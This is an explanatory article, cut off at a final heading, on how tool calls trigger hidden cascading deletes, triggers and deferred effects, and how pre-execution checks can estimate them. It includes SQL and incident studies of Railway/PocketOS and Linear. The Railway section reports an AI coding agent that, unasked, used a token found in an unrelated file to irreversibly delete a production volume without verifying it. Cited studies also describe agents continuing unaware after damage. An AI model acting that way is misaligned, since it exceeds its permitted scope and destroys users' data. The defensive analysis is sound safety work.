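# What a single tool call can set off: cascading deletes, triggers and other server-side effects

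## Why a request does not show everything it will do

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses each step of a task and carries it out by sending requests to other systems, such as databases, server clusters, cloud platforms and web services. Each structured request is called a *tool call*. A tool call typically names one object, such as a table, a disk or a customer record, but rules and code on the receiving server may then change or destroy many other objects that are not named in the request.

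The *reach* of a request is everything it changes or destroys, directly or through rules and code on the server. A *pre-execution check* is a procedure that estimates the reach before the request is allowed to run. The check needs information about hidden effects, so the main question is whether the rule behind each effect is stored where a program can find and interpret it.

### What a tool call contains

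Many agents make their calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to outside systems. In the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a page of the specification, each tool has a unique name, a description and a schema of the arguments it accepts. To use a tool, the agent's software sends the name and the arguments. Take an invented shop that offers a tool for deleting customers:

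```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "delete_customer",
    "arguments": { "customer_id": 42 }
  }
}
```

A real message also has an identifier and a few lines about the protocol version and the client. Since the July 2026 revision, each request is sent on its own, outside any session, according to the Model Context Protocol blog (2026). Each request also carries a credential (a key or token) that determines whose permissions apply. So the server receives a name, an argument and a credential, but not the agent's reason for the call or what the agent expects it to delete.

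The credential limits how much damage a call can do. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) uses the engineering term "blast radius" for everything one mistake can affect before somebody has to grant a new permission. It derives the blast radius from what the agent can effectively do, namely its credentials, file permissions, network routes and the services that will act for it. A narrower credential reduces the worst-case damage but doesn't show what a particular call will do.

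Real requests are just as short. In *Delete a customer*, a reference page from the payments company Stripe, the request consists of an identifier and a key, with no parameters. Besides deleting the customer, it immediately cancels their active subscriptions and removes all card details. The example reply has three fields: the identifier, the type of object and `"deleted": true`. An agent that saw only the request and the reply would not learn that the subscriptions had been cancelled. The shop can still retrieve a deleted customer to trace its history. *Delete a customer* from Chargebee, another billing company, describes a call that instead schedules the deletion, which becomes permanent a few minutes later.

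### The same request in five shops

Suppose five shops offer a `delete_customer` tool with the same description and schema, and an agent sends each shop the same request to delete customer 42.

One shop keeps orders in a table with a *foreign key*, a database rule that a value in one table (the child) must match a row in another (the parent):

```sql
CREATE TABLE orders (
  order_id    integer PRIMARY KEY,
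  customer_id integer REFERENCES customers ON DELETE CASCADE
);
```

If customer 42 has 310 orders, the database deletes them too. This is called a *cascade*, in which deleting an object automatically deletes or changes the objects that depend on it. The cascade continues to the order lines if their table also has the `ON DELETE CASCADE` clause. The *Constraints* chapter in the manual for PostgreSQL, an open-source database, describes the alternatives. With `RESTRICT`, the database refuses to delete a customer who still has orders. `NO ACTION`, the default, also causes an error if orders remain when the database checks, but the database can postpone that check until later in the transaction. `SET NULL` keeps the orders and empties their customer column. A word or two in a table definition, possibly written years ago, therefore determines whether the 310 orders are deleted. The database may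 not report the deletions, either. An older edition of Cockroach Labs' *Foreign Key Constraint* warns that `CASCADE` does not list the objects it drops or updates.

Still, this is the easy case to check, because a database stores descriptions of its tables, constraints, triggers and functions in a set of tables called its *catalog*. Querying the catalog is a form of *introspection*, which means getting a description of a system's structure and settings from the system itself. A check can query the catalog for every foreign key that points at `customers`, then count the rows where that key is 42.

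In another shop, the customer table has a *trigger*, which is code that the database runs automatically when somebody inserts, changes or deletes rows. This one adds up the customer's unpaid invoices and writes the total to a table of bad debts. The catalog lists the trigger and usually holds the text of its function, so a check can detect that something will happen, but finding out what requires analyzing the function's code. PostgreSQL's *Dependency Tracking* notes that anyone who builds a database from many tables, foreign keys, views, triggers and functions implicitly creates a net of dependencies.

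In other cases, the application itself makes the additional changes. For example, the program behind the tool might delete the row and then remove a folder of signed contracts from a separate file store. The database has no foreign key or trigger for this, and checking its catalog would not reveal that the contracts exist. The rule is in the application's source code, which the agent may not have access to.

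A fourth shop uses *soft delete*, which marks the customer as deleted but keeps the data recoverable for some time. Thirty days after the request, a timer purges the customer's archive. This purge is a *deferred effect*, one that happens hours, days or months after the request that caused it. Cluster software often produces something similar through a *controller*, a program that repeatedly compares a system's desired state with its actual state and acts to remove the difference. If the request changes the desired state, the controller carries out the deletions later, which may be long after the reply was sent.

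In the last shop, each customer has their own folder, which holds the nightly backup of their data. The folder is a *container*, an object whose deletion also deletes everything in it. A database server or a whole cloud account can also be a container. Here the request deletes both the customer's record and the backup that someone would have used to restore it.

Backups kept next to the data are vulnerable. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, ran small language models as agents on nine database engines and counted losses that the engine's own recovery features could not undo. In 215 of the 392 trials with such a loss, the only thing lost was a backup copy of the orders table. This was partly due to the test design, since one task told the agent to remove everything not on a list, and the list omitted the copy. The engine's defaults also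 mattered. Apache Cassandra, which takes a snapshot before it drops or empties a table, had no permanent loss in 432 trials, compared with 15% on MySQL and SQLite. (MySQL might have done better with its change log, which the test setup purged before each trial.) An estimate of a request's effects that lists the lost rows but omits the lost means of recovery therefore doesn't show whether the damage can be undone.

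### Declared rules, server-side code and state

The foreign key is a *declared rule*, an effect recorded as structured data that a program can read and follow. The trigger and the application's file deletion are *server-side code*, programs on the server that determine the effects as they run. Other effects depend on state, either at the moment of execution or later. The purge is one of these, even if its 30-day limit is a readable setting, because what it destroys depends on what the archive contains by then and on whether anybody has restored the customer or changed the limit. The backup could belong to any of the three groups, depending on whether the link between folder and contents is a documented rule, a behavior of the application or just a result of where somebody happened to put the file.

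Nair, Bechard and colleagues (2026), in *Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?*, give a formula for this in the setting of business software:

```
s(t+1) ~ P( s(t+1) | s(t), a(t), c )
```

Here s(t) is the content of the database before the request, a(t) is the request, c is the configuration of this customer's installation, and s(t+1) is the content afterwards. The request is only one of the three inputs that determine s(t+1). Administrators keep editing c, so a prediction that was right last month may be wrong today. A check is possible only because at least part of c can be read.

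Nair and colleagues used CascadeBench to test how much reading a system's rules helps a model predict which fields of which tables an action will change, and to what values. The score is the number of correct predictions as a percentage of all changes that were either predicted or real. Four leading models, all from 2025 or early 2026, scored about 10% without the rules, 30% to 32% when they could look the rules up in the system, and 38% to 42% with the relevant rules in the prompt. Looking the rules up worked nearly as well as putting them in the prompt, both for effects that followed from the schema and for chains of business rules. The main remaining gap was in cases where rules conflicted and the outcome depended on the order in which the engine ran them.

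The evidence comes from a single platform, ServiceNow, and the top score of about 40 is low. However, that score measures how well language models reason about rules. An ordinary program that follows foreign keys and counts rows would not make the same mistakes, but it would fail if the rule were a piece of code.

Even when every rule is known, a request's effects depend on the data at the moment it runs. If a check at 10:00 counts 310 orders and a new order arrives at 10:01, the request at 10:02 removes 311. If the request uses a filter such as "all customers inactive since 2023" instead of the number 42, even its direct targets depend on the data. Chen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) test whether models can identify such targets in *MongoBench*. Given a set of documents and a search filter for the database MongoDB, a model must return the identifiers of all documents that match. They argue that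 neither a valid query nor a correct final answer shows whether the agent knew beforehand what its query would do.

A check can also use a *dry run*, a mode in which a system processes a request and reports on it without keeping the result. In the best case, the dry run executes the server-side code against current data, so nobody has to read the code. It covers only what the system executes in that mode, so it will not show a purge due thirty days later.

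### Too small, too large, or unknown

Suppose a check reports that deleting customer 42 will remove one customer and 310 orders. If a trigger also cancels two shipments, the check has made an *underestimate* because it missed those cancellations. If the foreign key is `SET NULL`, the orders survive, so the 310 deletions were an *overestimate*. A single estimate can contain both errors.

Underestimating a call's effects lets a destructive call through with a number that makes it look safe, while overestimating them stops a harmless call or interrupts a person with a question. *Look Before You Leap* (2026), a paper on checks that admit or refuse an agent's action before it runs, accepts occasional refusals of valid actions on the ground that these are recoverable but the harm from a bad action may not be. That seems right for a single call but less convincing over thousands, because people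 who see an alarm at every deletion may well start approving without reading.

Some designs deliberately overestimate what a call will touch. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), each tool has a declared pattern of the resources it reads and writes, and any argument still unknown during the analysis becomes a wildcard. For the shop, `customer:{customer_id}` would become `customer:*`, meaning every customer, until the ID 42 is filled in. This protects against a missing argument, but not against a pattern whose author forgot to include the orders.

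When a check meets a trigger function it cannot analyse, or an application whose source it cannot read, it should report "unknown", because any number would be a guess and zero would be the worst guess. Preferably, it should also include what it does know: one customer, at least 310 orders, plus whatever the unread function does. Kubernetes, the widely used software for running programs on clusters, has had a way to declare such unknown effects. Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* covers hooks, which are outside programs that the cluster consults before it accepts a request. Each hook's configuration has a field for side effects. Red Hat's reference gives the permitted values as `None` and `NoneOnDryRun`, with `Some` and `Unknown` also available to hooks created under an older version of the interface. According to the same reference text as reproduced by Materialize, the server rejects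 dry-run requests, which are rehearsals that should have no real side effects, if they match certain hooks.

How to handle an "unknown" is a separate decision. In a *Look Before You Leap* example about a shell command's options, the check abstains and lets the command through, because a cruder check would have rejected a valid one. That default looks much too permissive for a deletion. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, prefer conservative defaults in their scheme for rating how reversible a tool call is. On 2,158 recorded agent runs, their guard held back the relevant action in all 29 runs with an attributable successful attack, compared with 18 for a simple read/write split, and it added nine approval points across 1,209 benign runs. Caution may therefore require fewer extra approvals than one would expect, but the underlying ratings are contestable because a single AI-assisted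 reviewer approved 148 of them, and only 75 matched the registry.

### Why agents make this harder than scripts

A script that deletes closed accounts every night is subject to the same foreign keys and triggers. But its author wrote it for this shop's tables, tried it on test data, and learned about the trigger from that test or from a colleague. After that, the script sends much the same request each night.

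An agent often writes a call that nobody has run before and sends it seconds later. Its information about the system comes from a list of tool names and descriptions. The Model Context Protocol calls its tools "model-controlled" because the model can find and invoke them by itself. The specification also recommends that a person be able to refuse a call. That is sensible, but a person who sees only `delete_customer` and `42` has no more information than the agent about what else the call will affect.

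The reply to a request does not show everything either. In *World of Workflows*, Gupta, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents in a business system with more than 4,000 rules and 55 active workflows. In one of their examples, an agent assigns two pieces of equipment to an employee. The employee now has more than three, so a workflow lowers their security clearance, which triggers another workflow that removes equipment they already had. The agent receives only success messages. When Gupta and colleagues showed agents the log of actual database changes, their task completion rate rose as much as sevenfold, which suggests that missing information caused much of the failure.

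Agents are also poor at noticing damage afterwards. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collected 207 reports of incidents and exploits involving agents and file systems. In 68% of the reports that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. People mostly report what went badly, so this figure doesn't show how agents behave in general. In the controlled trials by Kaya and colleagues, agents left no usable account of the damage in at least 20% of the trials that caused any, mostly because they ran out of turns before reporting.

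Unlike the old script, agents can look things up before every call, and this alone produced the jump from 10 to around 30 on CascadeBench. They need permission to read the rules, however, and Nair and colleagues note that where access controls hide the rules, their agent must again predict from the prompt alone.

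## Railway, April 2026: one API call that deleted a volume and its backups

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The database ran on Railway, a cloud platform, and the deletion took a single API request. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, published his account on X the next day. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gave Railway's side. They agree about the request and differ about the backups. (Several outlets date the deletion to the 25th, but that is the date of Crane's post, which puts it "yesterday afternoon". The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page also gives the 24th.)

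### From a staging task to the production database

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to Crane, it was doing a routine task in PocketOS's *staging* environment, where developers try out changes before they put them into *production*, the system that customers use. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a *volume*, Railway's term for a persistent disk. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It needed an API token for this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains from the command line, and he writes that Railway's token form gave no warning that it could also delete volumes. The agent then sent this request (both accounts shorten the identifier):

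```graphql
mutation {
  volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...")
}
```

The volume contained the production database, and the deletion took nine seconds. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether environments shared the volume ID. A model's explanation after the event is weak evidence of what led to the call, but somebody should have checked both points.

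On Saturday morning, people arrived to pick up rental cars and the rental firms had no record of them. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild the missing bookings from Stripe payments, calendars and confirmation emails. When he published his post, more than 30 hours had passed and Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an incident entry with AI-generated text, describes a 30-hour outage, but that figure is the time that had passed when Crane wrote, and the disruption continued after that. Railway had recovered the data by 27 April, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

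### What the request disclosed

Railway's API uses GraphQL, in which clients send queries to read data and mutations to change it. Railway's examples send queries by HTTP POST, and the agent sent its mutation the same way, so the HTTP method doesn't distinguish a lookup from a deletion. A reader could tell from the text of the request that it would delete a volume, identified by an opaque ID, but not whether the volume belonged to production or staging, what it held, which service was using it, or whether any backups depended on it.

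The agent couldn't have added much to the call. In an older copy of the API's schema, packaged with Railway's command-line program, `volumeDelete` takes only the volume ID, so the caller can't request a dry run or name an environment. It returns only true or false, which gives the caller little information. In August 2026 a customer, meirelon, reported in *Detached volumes can't be deleted* that `volumeDelete` had returned `true` for a volume that was still there afterwards.

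The missing environment argument may have mattered. In the older schema, a volume belongs to a project and can have an *instance* in each of the project's environments, with its own size and state. If somebody creates a volume without choosing an environment, Railway deploys it to all of them. One volume ID can therefore refer to both a staging disk and a production disk. The mutation for updating an instance has an optional environment argument, with a documented warning that omitting it changes every instance. `volumeDelete` has neither the argument nor the warning. If PocketOS's volume had instances in both environments, the agent could not have used `volumeDelete` to delete only the staging one. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab confirms this, and the agent may instead have picked the ID of a volume that existed only in production.

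### One action through three interfaces

The request also didn't show whether the deletion could be undone. When a person deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard, Railway waited 48 hours before deleting it, and the person could undo the deletion during that time. Abdelwahab writes that until the week of the incident, calling `volumeDelete` through the API deleted the volume immediately, with no way to undo it.

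Railway's *Public API* describes the public API as the same one that powers the dashboard. But in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a forum thread started by sungkhum, Railway's staff explained that dashboard deletions took a path with a grace period, whereas PocketOS's request had called a mutation without one. The server thus had two ways to delete a volume, and the name `volumeDelete` did not indicate that it was the immediate one.

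Abdelwahab describes it as a legacy endpoint, but Railway's older schema does not mark it as deprecated, though it marks some other operations that way, and customers were still using it. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) described a database that would not start because two volumes were mounted at the same path. The customer used `volumeDelete` to remove one of them and mistakenly deleted the one with the production data. A Railway employee answered that the API deleted volumes immediately and permanently, and that the 48-hour window described in the Volumes documentation applied only to the dashboard. A check based on the assumption that the window covered every deletion would have rated both calls as recoverable.

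According to the reference for Railway's command-line program, `railway volume delete` has a confirmation step, which the caller can skip with `--yes`, and an option for a two-factor code. The command for deleting a single file from a volume won't run when an AI agent invokes it, but the reference lists no such restriction for deleting the whole volume. That looks backwards, unless the reason is that a deleted volume now stays recoverable for two days.

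### Two accounts of the backups

Crane writes that Railway kept PocketOS's volume backups in the same volume as the data, so the call destroyed both. He bases this on a caveat in Railway's *Backups*: "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." In his view, a backup stored this way protects against none of the failures that matter.

Abdelwahab says the API call "performed a cascading delete on the model", which made the backups *look* unavailable in the dashboard. The "model" is presumably Railway's data model, its records of customers' volumes and backups. He adds that Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" offsite for every customer, including those who never set up backups.

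The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The caveat Crane cites is a rule about what gets deleted and doesn't establish where the backups are. If Railway's code deletes a volume's backup records along with the volume, the customer loses access to the backups wherever the data is. But *Backups* describes them as incremental and copy-on-write, meaning that a backup shares unchanged data with the volume instead of duplicating it. Systems of this kind usually keep both on the same storage, which gives Crane's reading some support. Outsiders can't determine where Railway stores its backups. When another customer, char-perc, asked in *Backup security / reliability*, the accepted answer was that internal infrastructure was not for public discussion, and Abdelwahab doesn't specify which copy Railway used for the recovery.

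The difference didn't help PocketOS that weekend. Every recent backup Crane could reach had disappeared with the volume it was supposed to protect, and only Railway's staff could get at the usable copy that still existed. Automated database backups on AWS can also depend on the database they protect.

The year before, a Railway customer, tlonny, had asked for protection against this kind of loss in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*. They often wiped test volumes and feared wiping production by accident. Another user replied that it didn't seem possible.

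After the incident, Railway gave API deletions the same 48-hour delay as the dashboard and delayed the deletion of the backups. The fix doesn't seem to cover wiping a volume, a separate operation that empties the volume without deleting it. In May 2026, muckenhammer-create was told in *Production Data Loss* (2026) that the grace period applies to deleted volumes but not to wiped ones. In August, Railway still warned in its guide to Postgres backups that wiping a volume deletes all its backups.

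### What a check could have found

Suppose that a pre-execution check had intercepted the request on 24 April and could use the same token. It could have listed the volumes in each project the token could access, found the one whose ID matched, and asked for its instances. Based on the older schema, the query would look roughly like this:

```graphql
query {
  project(id: "...") {
    volumes { edges { node {
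      id
      name
      volumeInstances { edges { node {
        environment { name }
        service { name }
        mountPath
        currentSizeMB
        state
      } } }
    } } }
  }
}
```

The result would have included the name of each environment, the service attached to the volume, the amount of data on the volume, and the mount path, which is the folder where the service finds the disk. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* recommends `/var/lib/postgresql/data` for PostgreSQL. A very simple program could have stopped the call based on that path and an environment called "production". The same page documents a query that lists the backups of a volume instance, so the check could probably have counted those too.

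Whether the backups would survive is harder to determine. The API supports introspection, and Railway's command-line program can now look up any operation in the live schema, but what comes back is its arguments and return type. A GraphQL schema can record that a volume has instances. It has no equivalent of `ON DELETE CASCADE`, so a check that finds five backups can't tell from the schema whether they will be deleted with the volume or kept. For that it would have needed other sources, and some of the facts were not public at all:

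| Fact about the deletion | Where it was recorded |
|---|---|
| Environment, attached service, mount path, size | The API, by query |
| Which backups existed | The API, by query |
| That deletion through the API was permanent | The API documentation |
| That the 48-hour window did not apply | A Railway employee's reply in a customer's forum thread |
| That the backups would go too | Only hinted at: the caveat in *Backups* is about wiping, and the API page's warning about deletion mentions only the volume and its data |
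| That the call would cascade to the backup records | Railway's code |
| Whether Railway could still recover the data | Railway's staff, who had no answer for Crane after 30 hours |

A cautious check, which uses the worst case wherever information is missing, would have predicted the permanent loss of a production database and all its volume backups. Railway recovered the data, so this would have been an overestimate, but it would have been the right basis for refusing the call. The check wouldn't have required access to Railway's code, because the environment name alone contradicted the agent's guess.

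### The objection about the token and the agent

Many readers put the blame elsewhere. Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, blames the agent's production-level access, poor separation of environments and the lack of independent backups. The Freedom of the Press Foundation partly blames the decision to give an agent access to production. On this view, the hidden effects of `volumeDelete` hardly matter, because the agent should never have had a token that could call it on production, and should not have used one it found.

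Crane claims that every Railway token is effectively "root", with full power over everything. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offers several scopes, and that this token had the broadest one, covering the whole account, because the form didn't make the choice clear. Railway's documentation lists a project token that works in only one environment, so Crane is wrong that tokens can't be limited to an environment. But he seems to be right that a customer can't limit a token to one kind of operation, such as editing domains, since none of the three types Railway lists does so. A token restricted to staging would probably have prevented this deletion, but one restricted to production, for managing the production domains, might not have.

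The objection is sound as a matter of prevention, because narrowing a token is easier than predicting a call's effects and works even when nobody knows what they will be. But it doesn't make the call any more informative, which matters whenever the caller is entitled to make it. The customer who lost data on 13 April had permission to delete volumes in that project and intended to delete one, but the request contained only an identifier, and it was the wrong one. Nothing in the thread suggests that an agent was involved. A careful agent with a legitimate instruction to remove an unused volume would be in the same position.

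The agent's conduct affects where a check has to run. This agent had a token that would have let it look up the volume, but by its own account it didn't verify anything, so it would probably have skipped an optional check. A check built into Railway's official agent tools would also have missed the request, because the agent called the API directly with `curl`, a general-purpose program for sending web requests. Abdelwahab recommends Railway's MCP server, which has a fixed set of tools and short-lived tokens, and claims that an agent can't "go rogue" there. That is true only if the agent can't find another token in some file. The new 48-hour delay is more robust because it runs on Railway's server, covers API calls from any program, and doesn't require anyone to predict what a call will destroy. It does require somebody to notice the loss within two days, and in this case Crane contacted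 Railway within ten minutes.

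## Linear, January 2024: foreign keys and how to compute what they will delete

On 24 January 2024, engineers at Linear, which makes project-planning software, ran a small change on their production database that emptied the tables holding customers' comments, notifications and issue descriptions. *Post mortem on Linear incident from Jan 24th, 2024* (Lallo, 2024) calls it the largest incident in Linear's five-year history. Engineers wrote and reviewed the change, and the post-mortem mentions no AI agent, but an agent could easily send the same statement. Unlike in the Railway case, the engineers could have listed the affected tables in advance from the database's catalog.

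### A migration that several engineers had reviewed

A *migration* is a script that changes a database's structure or contents as part of a software release. Linear's engineers had created two new tables for a feature still in development and filled them with data from existing tables. They later judged that data faulty, so they wrote a migration to empty the new tables and copy the data again. Only the engineers working on the feature used these tables, which made the deletion seem safe. The migration used this statement:

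```sql
TRUNCATE TABLE <new_table> CASCADE;
```

They expected it to remove the new table's rows, plus any test data that referred to them. In fact, it removed every row of every table with a foreign key to the new table. Linear lost all its issue and document descriptions, comments, notifications, favorites and reactions.

The author had tested the migration locally, and several engineers had reviewed it. Linear also had automatic warnings for dangerous migrations, such as large indexing operations, but evidently none of them stopped this one.

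| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 January, 04:47 | A full backup finishes |
| 07:01 | Engineers merge the migration |
| 07:20 | The migration finishes |
| 07:52 | Staff notice strange notifications in the app |
| 08:10 | Linear starts a critical incident and pages more engineers |
| 09:56 | Linear blocks all use of the app |
| 10:48 | The app returns with the data from 04:47 |
| 25 January, 17:49 | Engineers begin restoring the missing changes |
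| 26 January, 08:39 | They finish the last workspace |

Caches hid the loss for about 30 minutes. Linear's app keeps most of a workspace's data on the user's device, and a second cache sits in front of the database. When the application changes something, its sync engine updates both. The migration deleted rows directly in the database, so the sync engine sent no updates and users still saw the deleted comments. The caches usually last 24 hours. Only attempts to change a deleted object caused errors, and Linear's monitoring classed those as normal synchronization lag. Notifications revealed the problem because the app creates and deletes them constantly.

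Caching was also one of the main reasons the local test missed the problem. An engineer later found that all the notifications in their own local database were gone, so the test had caused the same damage, but nobody had checked the tables. Counting the rows before and after the test would have revealed the loss.

Restoring the 04:47 backup brought back the deleted tables but discarded five hours of customers' work. Linear could in principle have restored the database to its state at 07:01, but its engineers had never tested that procedure and didn't consider it. 12% of workspaces had data unavailable until the restoration finished, and another 7% were missing automated changes. The sync engine had kept a log of every change, so the engineers could replay the missing ones, starting with a dry run for each workspace. They restored over 99% of the lost data within 36 hours. Conflicts made 4,136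 logged changes unrecoverable, and Linear asked customers who had created a workspace during the five lost hours to create it again.

### Two meanings of CASCADE

`TRUNCATE ... CASCADE` works differently from a foreign key with `ON DELETE CASCADE`, but Linear's engineers expected the two to do roughly the same thing.

For each row a `DELETE` statement removes, the database looks for child rows that refer to it and applies the action in the foreign key's definition. This doesn't affect child rows that refer to some other parent or whose reference is null.

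`TRUNCATE` is fast because it empties a table without reading the rows, so it can't identify which child rows refer to the ones it removes. According to PostgreSQL's *TRUNCATE* reference page, the database normally refuses to truncate a table that others refer to, unless the same command truncates them too. With `CASCADE`, it also empties those tables, then the tables that refer to them, and so on. The page warns readers to "be very careful when using this option".

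`TRUNCATE ... CASCADE` ignores a foreign key's `ON DELETE` action. *Fix TRUNCATE .. CASCADE on partitions*, a change to PostgreSQL's source code, shows that the server selects foreign keys by the table they refer to, and the relevant lines contain no check of the delete action. Marking a key `SET NULL` or `RESTRICT` therefore doesn't protect the referring table's rows, and a table loses all its rows even if its foreign key column is null in every row.

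That explains how truncating a table without real users could delete production data. Lallo doesn't describe the columns involved, but a new column in one existing table that referenced the new table would have been enough. Without `CASCADE`, PostgreSQL would have returned an error. With it, PostgreSQL prints a notice for each additional table it truncates, but only once the statement is already running, and a migration tool may hide the notices.

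### Foreign keys as a graph

To compute the reach of either statement, treat each table as a point and each foreign key as an arrow from parent to child. Deletions travel along the arrows. PostgreSQL's *pg_constraint* documents the catalog table that stores them. Four columns are enough to draw the graph:

- `contype` is `f` for a foreign key.
- `confrelid` identifies the parent table.
- `conrelid` identifies the child table.
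- `confdeltype` gives the delete action as one letter.

| Letter | Action | Effect when a `DELETE` removes the parent row |
|---|---|---|
| `c` | `CASCADE` | Deletes the child row, then applies the actions of any keys that point at it |
| `n` | `SET NULL` | Keeps the child row and empties its referring columns |
| `d` | `SET DEFAULT` | Keeps the child row and puts the default value in its referring columns |
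| `r` | `RESTRICT` | Refuses the deletion |
| `a` | `NO ACTION` | Returns an error if the child row still lacks a valid parent when the database checks |

`SET NULL` and `SET DEFAULT` can also make a deletion fail, because PostgreSQL still enforces the child table's constraints. The deletion fails if it would set a `NOT NULL` column to null, or set the foreign key to a default value that matches no parent row. Either action can be limited to some of the key's columns, which PostgreSQL lists in `confdelsetcols`.

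This query starts at `customers` and collects the tables in which a `DELETE` could remove rows. It then lists every foreign key that points at one of them:

```sql
WITH RECURSIVE reach(tbl) AS (
    SELECT 'customers'::regclass::oid
  UNION
    SELECT c.conrelid
    FROM reach r
    JOIN pg_constraint c ON c.confrelid = r.tbl
    WHERE c.contype = 'f'
      AND c.confdeltype = 'c'   -- leave out for TRUNCATE ... CASCADE
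)
SELECT c.confrelid::regclass AS parent,
       c.conrelid::regclass  AS child,
       c.confdeltype, c.condeferred, c.conname
FROM reach r
JOIN pg_constraint c ON c.confrelid = r.tbl
WHERE c.contype = 'f';
```

The part before `UNION` supplies the starting table. The part after it runs repeatedly, each time adding the children of the tables found in the previous round. Foreign keys can form a cycle, for example when departments refer to their managers and employees refer to their departments. `UNION` discards any table already in the result, so the query still ends, whereas `UNION ALL` would keep adding the same tables forever.

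`DELETE` cascades only through foreign keys marked `c`, while `TRUNCATE ... CASCADE` follows all of them. The server's own procedure for truncation is much the same. According to a comment in *Fix FK checks of TRUNCATE involving partitioned tables*, another change to PostgreSQL's code, it takes several iterations to find the indirectly dependent tables.

### A worked example

Here is a larger version of the invented shop. It has six tables, and `tiers` is a new one for a loyalty scheme that the developers are still testing:

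```sql
CREATE TABLE tiers (
  tier_id     integer PRIMARY KEY
);
CREATE TABLE customers (
  customer_id integer PRIMARY KEY,
  tier_id     integer REFERENCES tiers ON DELETE SET NULL,
  referred_by integer REFERENCES customers ON DELETE SET NULL
);
CREATE TABLE orders (
  order_id    integer PRIMARY KEY,
  customer_id integer REFERENCES customers ON DELETE CASCADE
);
CREATE TABLE order_lines (
  line_id     integer PRIMARY KEY,
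  order_id    integer REFERENCES orders ON DELETE CASCADE
);
CREATE TABLE invoices (
  invoice_id  integer PRIMARY KEY,
  order_id    integer REFERENCES orders ON DELETE RESTRICT
);
CREATE TABLE posts (
  post_id     integer PRIMARY KEY,
  author_id   integer REFERENCES customers ON DELETE CASCADE,
  reply_to    integer REFERENCES posts ON DELETE CASCADE
);
```

Suppose an agent wants to run `DELETE FROM customers WHERE customer_id = 42`. The recursive part of the catalog query finds four tables that could lose rows: `customers`, `orders`, `order_lines` and `posts`. The full result also includes a `SET NULL` key from `customers` to itself and a `RESTRICT` key from `invoices` to `orders`. The `tiers` table doesn't appear, because deleting a child never affects its parent.

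A list of tables isn't yet a count, since most of the 60,000 orders belong to other customers. The check has to follow the same arrows again, this time with rows:

1. Put the target row in a set.
2. For every `CASCADE` key, find child rows that refer to a row in the set, and add those that it doesn't already contain.
3. Repeat until a round adds nothing. This must happen eventually, since the database has a finite number of rows and each can enter the set only once.
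4. For every `SET NULL` and `SET DEFAULT` key, count the rows outside the set that refer to a row in it. These rows will change.
5. For every `RESTRICT` and `NO ACTION` key, look for rows that refer to a row in the set. These may block the deletion.

A program can generate the necessary joins, because `conkey` and `confkey` in `pg_constraint` list the columns to match. For customer 42 they amount to this:

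```sql
WITH RECURSIVE
lost_orders AS (
    SELECT order_id FROM orders WHERE customer_id = 42
),
lost_posts AS (
    SELECT post_id FROM posts WHERE author_id = 42
  UNION
    SELECT p.post_id
    FROM posts p JOIN lost_posts l ON p.reply_to = l.post_id
)
SELECT
  (SELECT count(*) FROM lost_orders)                       AS orders,
  (SELECT count(*) FROM order_lines
     JOIN lost_orders USING (order_id))                    AS order_lines,
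  (SELECT count(*) FROM lost_posts)                        AS posts,
  (SELECT count(*) FROM customers WHERE referred_by = 42)  AS changed,
  (SELECT count(*) FROM invoices
     JOIN lost_orders USING (order_id))                    AS blocking;
```

Say it returns 310 orders, 870 order lines, 25 posts, 3 changed customers and 4 blocking invoices. Customer 42 wrote 12 of the posts. Other customers wrote nine replies to those posts and four replies to the replies. The self-referencing key deletes these 13 too, so a check that counted only customer 42's own posts would miss them.

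The three customers whom customer 42 referred keep their accounts and lose only the value in `referred_by`. The cascade stops there, so their orders are safe. (A `SET NULL` could have further effects if some other key referred to the emptied column, because that key's `ON UPDATE` action would then apply.)

The correct prediction is an error, because the four invoices block the delete. No cascade reaches them, and their foreign key is set to `RESTRICT`, so PostgreSQL rejects the whole statement and deletes nothing, not even the 25 posts unrelated to invoices.

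A useful check would still report the other numbers, because an agent that gets an error may well delete the four invoices and try again. With the invoices gone, nothing would prevent the cascade, and two requests that each look small would together remove 1,210 rows.

Now suppose that the developers, like those at Linear, want to clear three test rows out of `tiers`:

| Table | Rows before | Deleting customer 42, once the invoices are gone | `TRUNCATE tiers CASCADE` |
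|---|---|---|---|
| `tiers` | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| `customers` | 5,000 | 1, with 3 others changed | 5,000 |
| `orders` | 60,000 | 310 | 60,000 |
| `order_lines` | 160,000 | 870 | 160,000 |
| `invoices` | 900 | 0 | 900 |
| `posts` | 9,000 | 25 | 9,000 |
| Total deleted | | 1,206 | 234,903 |

`DELETE FROM tiers` would remove three rows and set `tier_id` to null for the few customers who had one. `TRUNCATE tiers CASCADE` empties every table in the shop's database. It follows the `SET NULL` key to `customers` and continues from there to the other tables, including through the `RESTRICT` key that had protected the invoices. The list of affected tables, which requires no joins, would have been enough reason to stop the command.

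### When NO ACTION lets a deletion through

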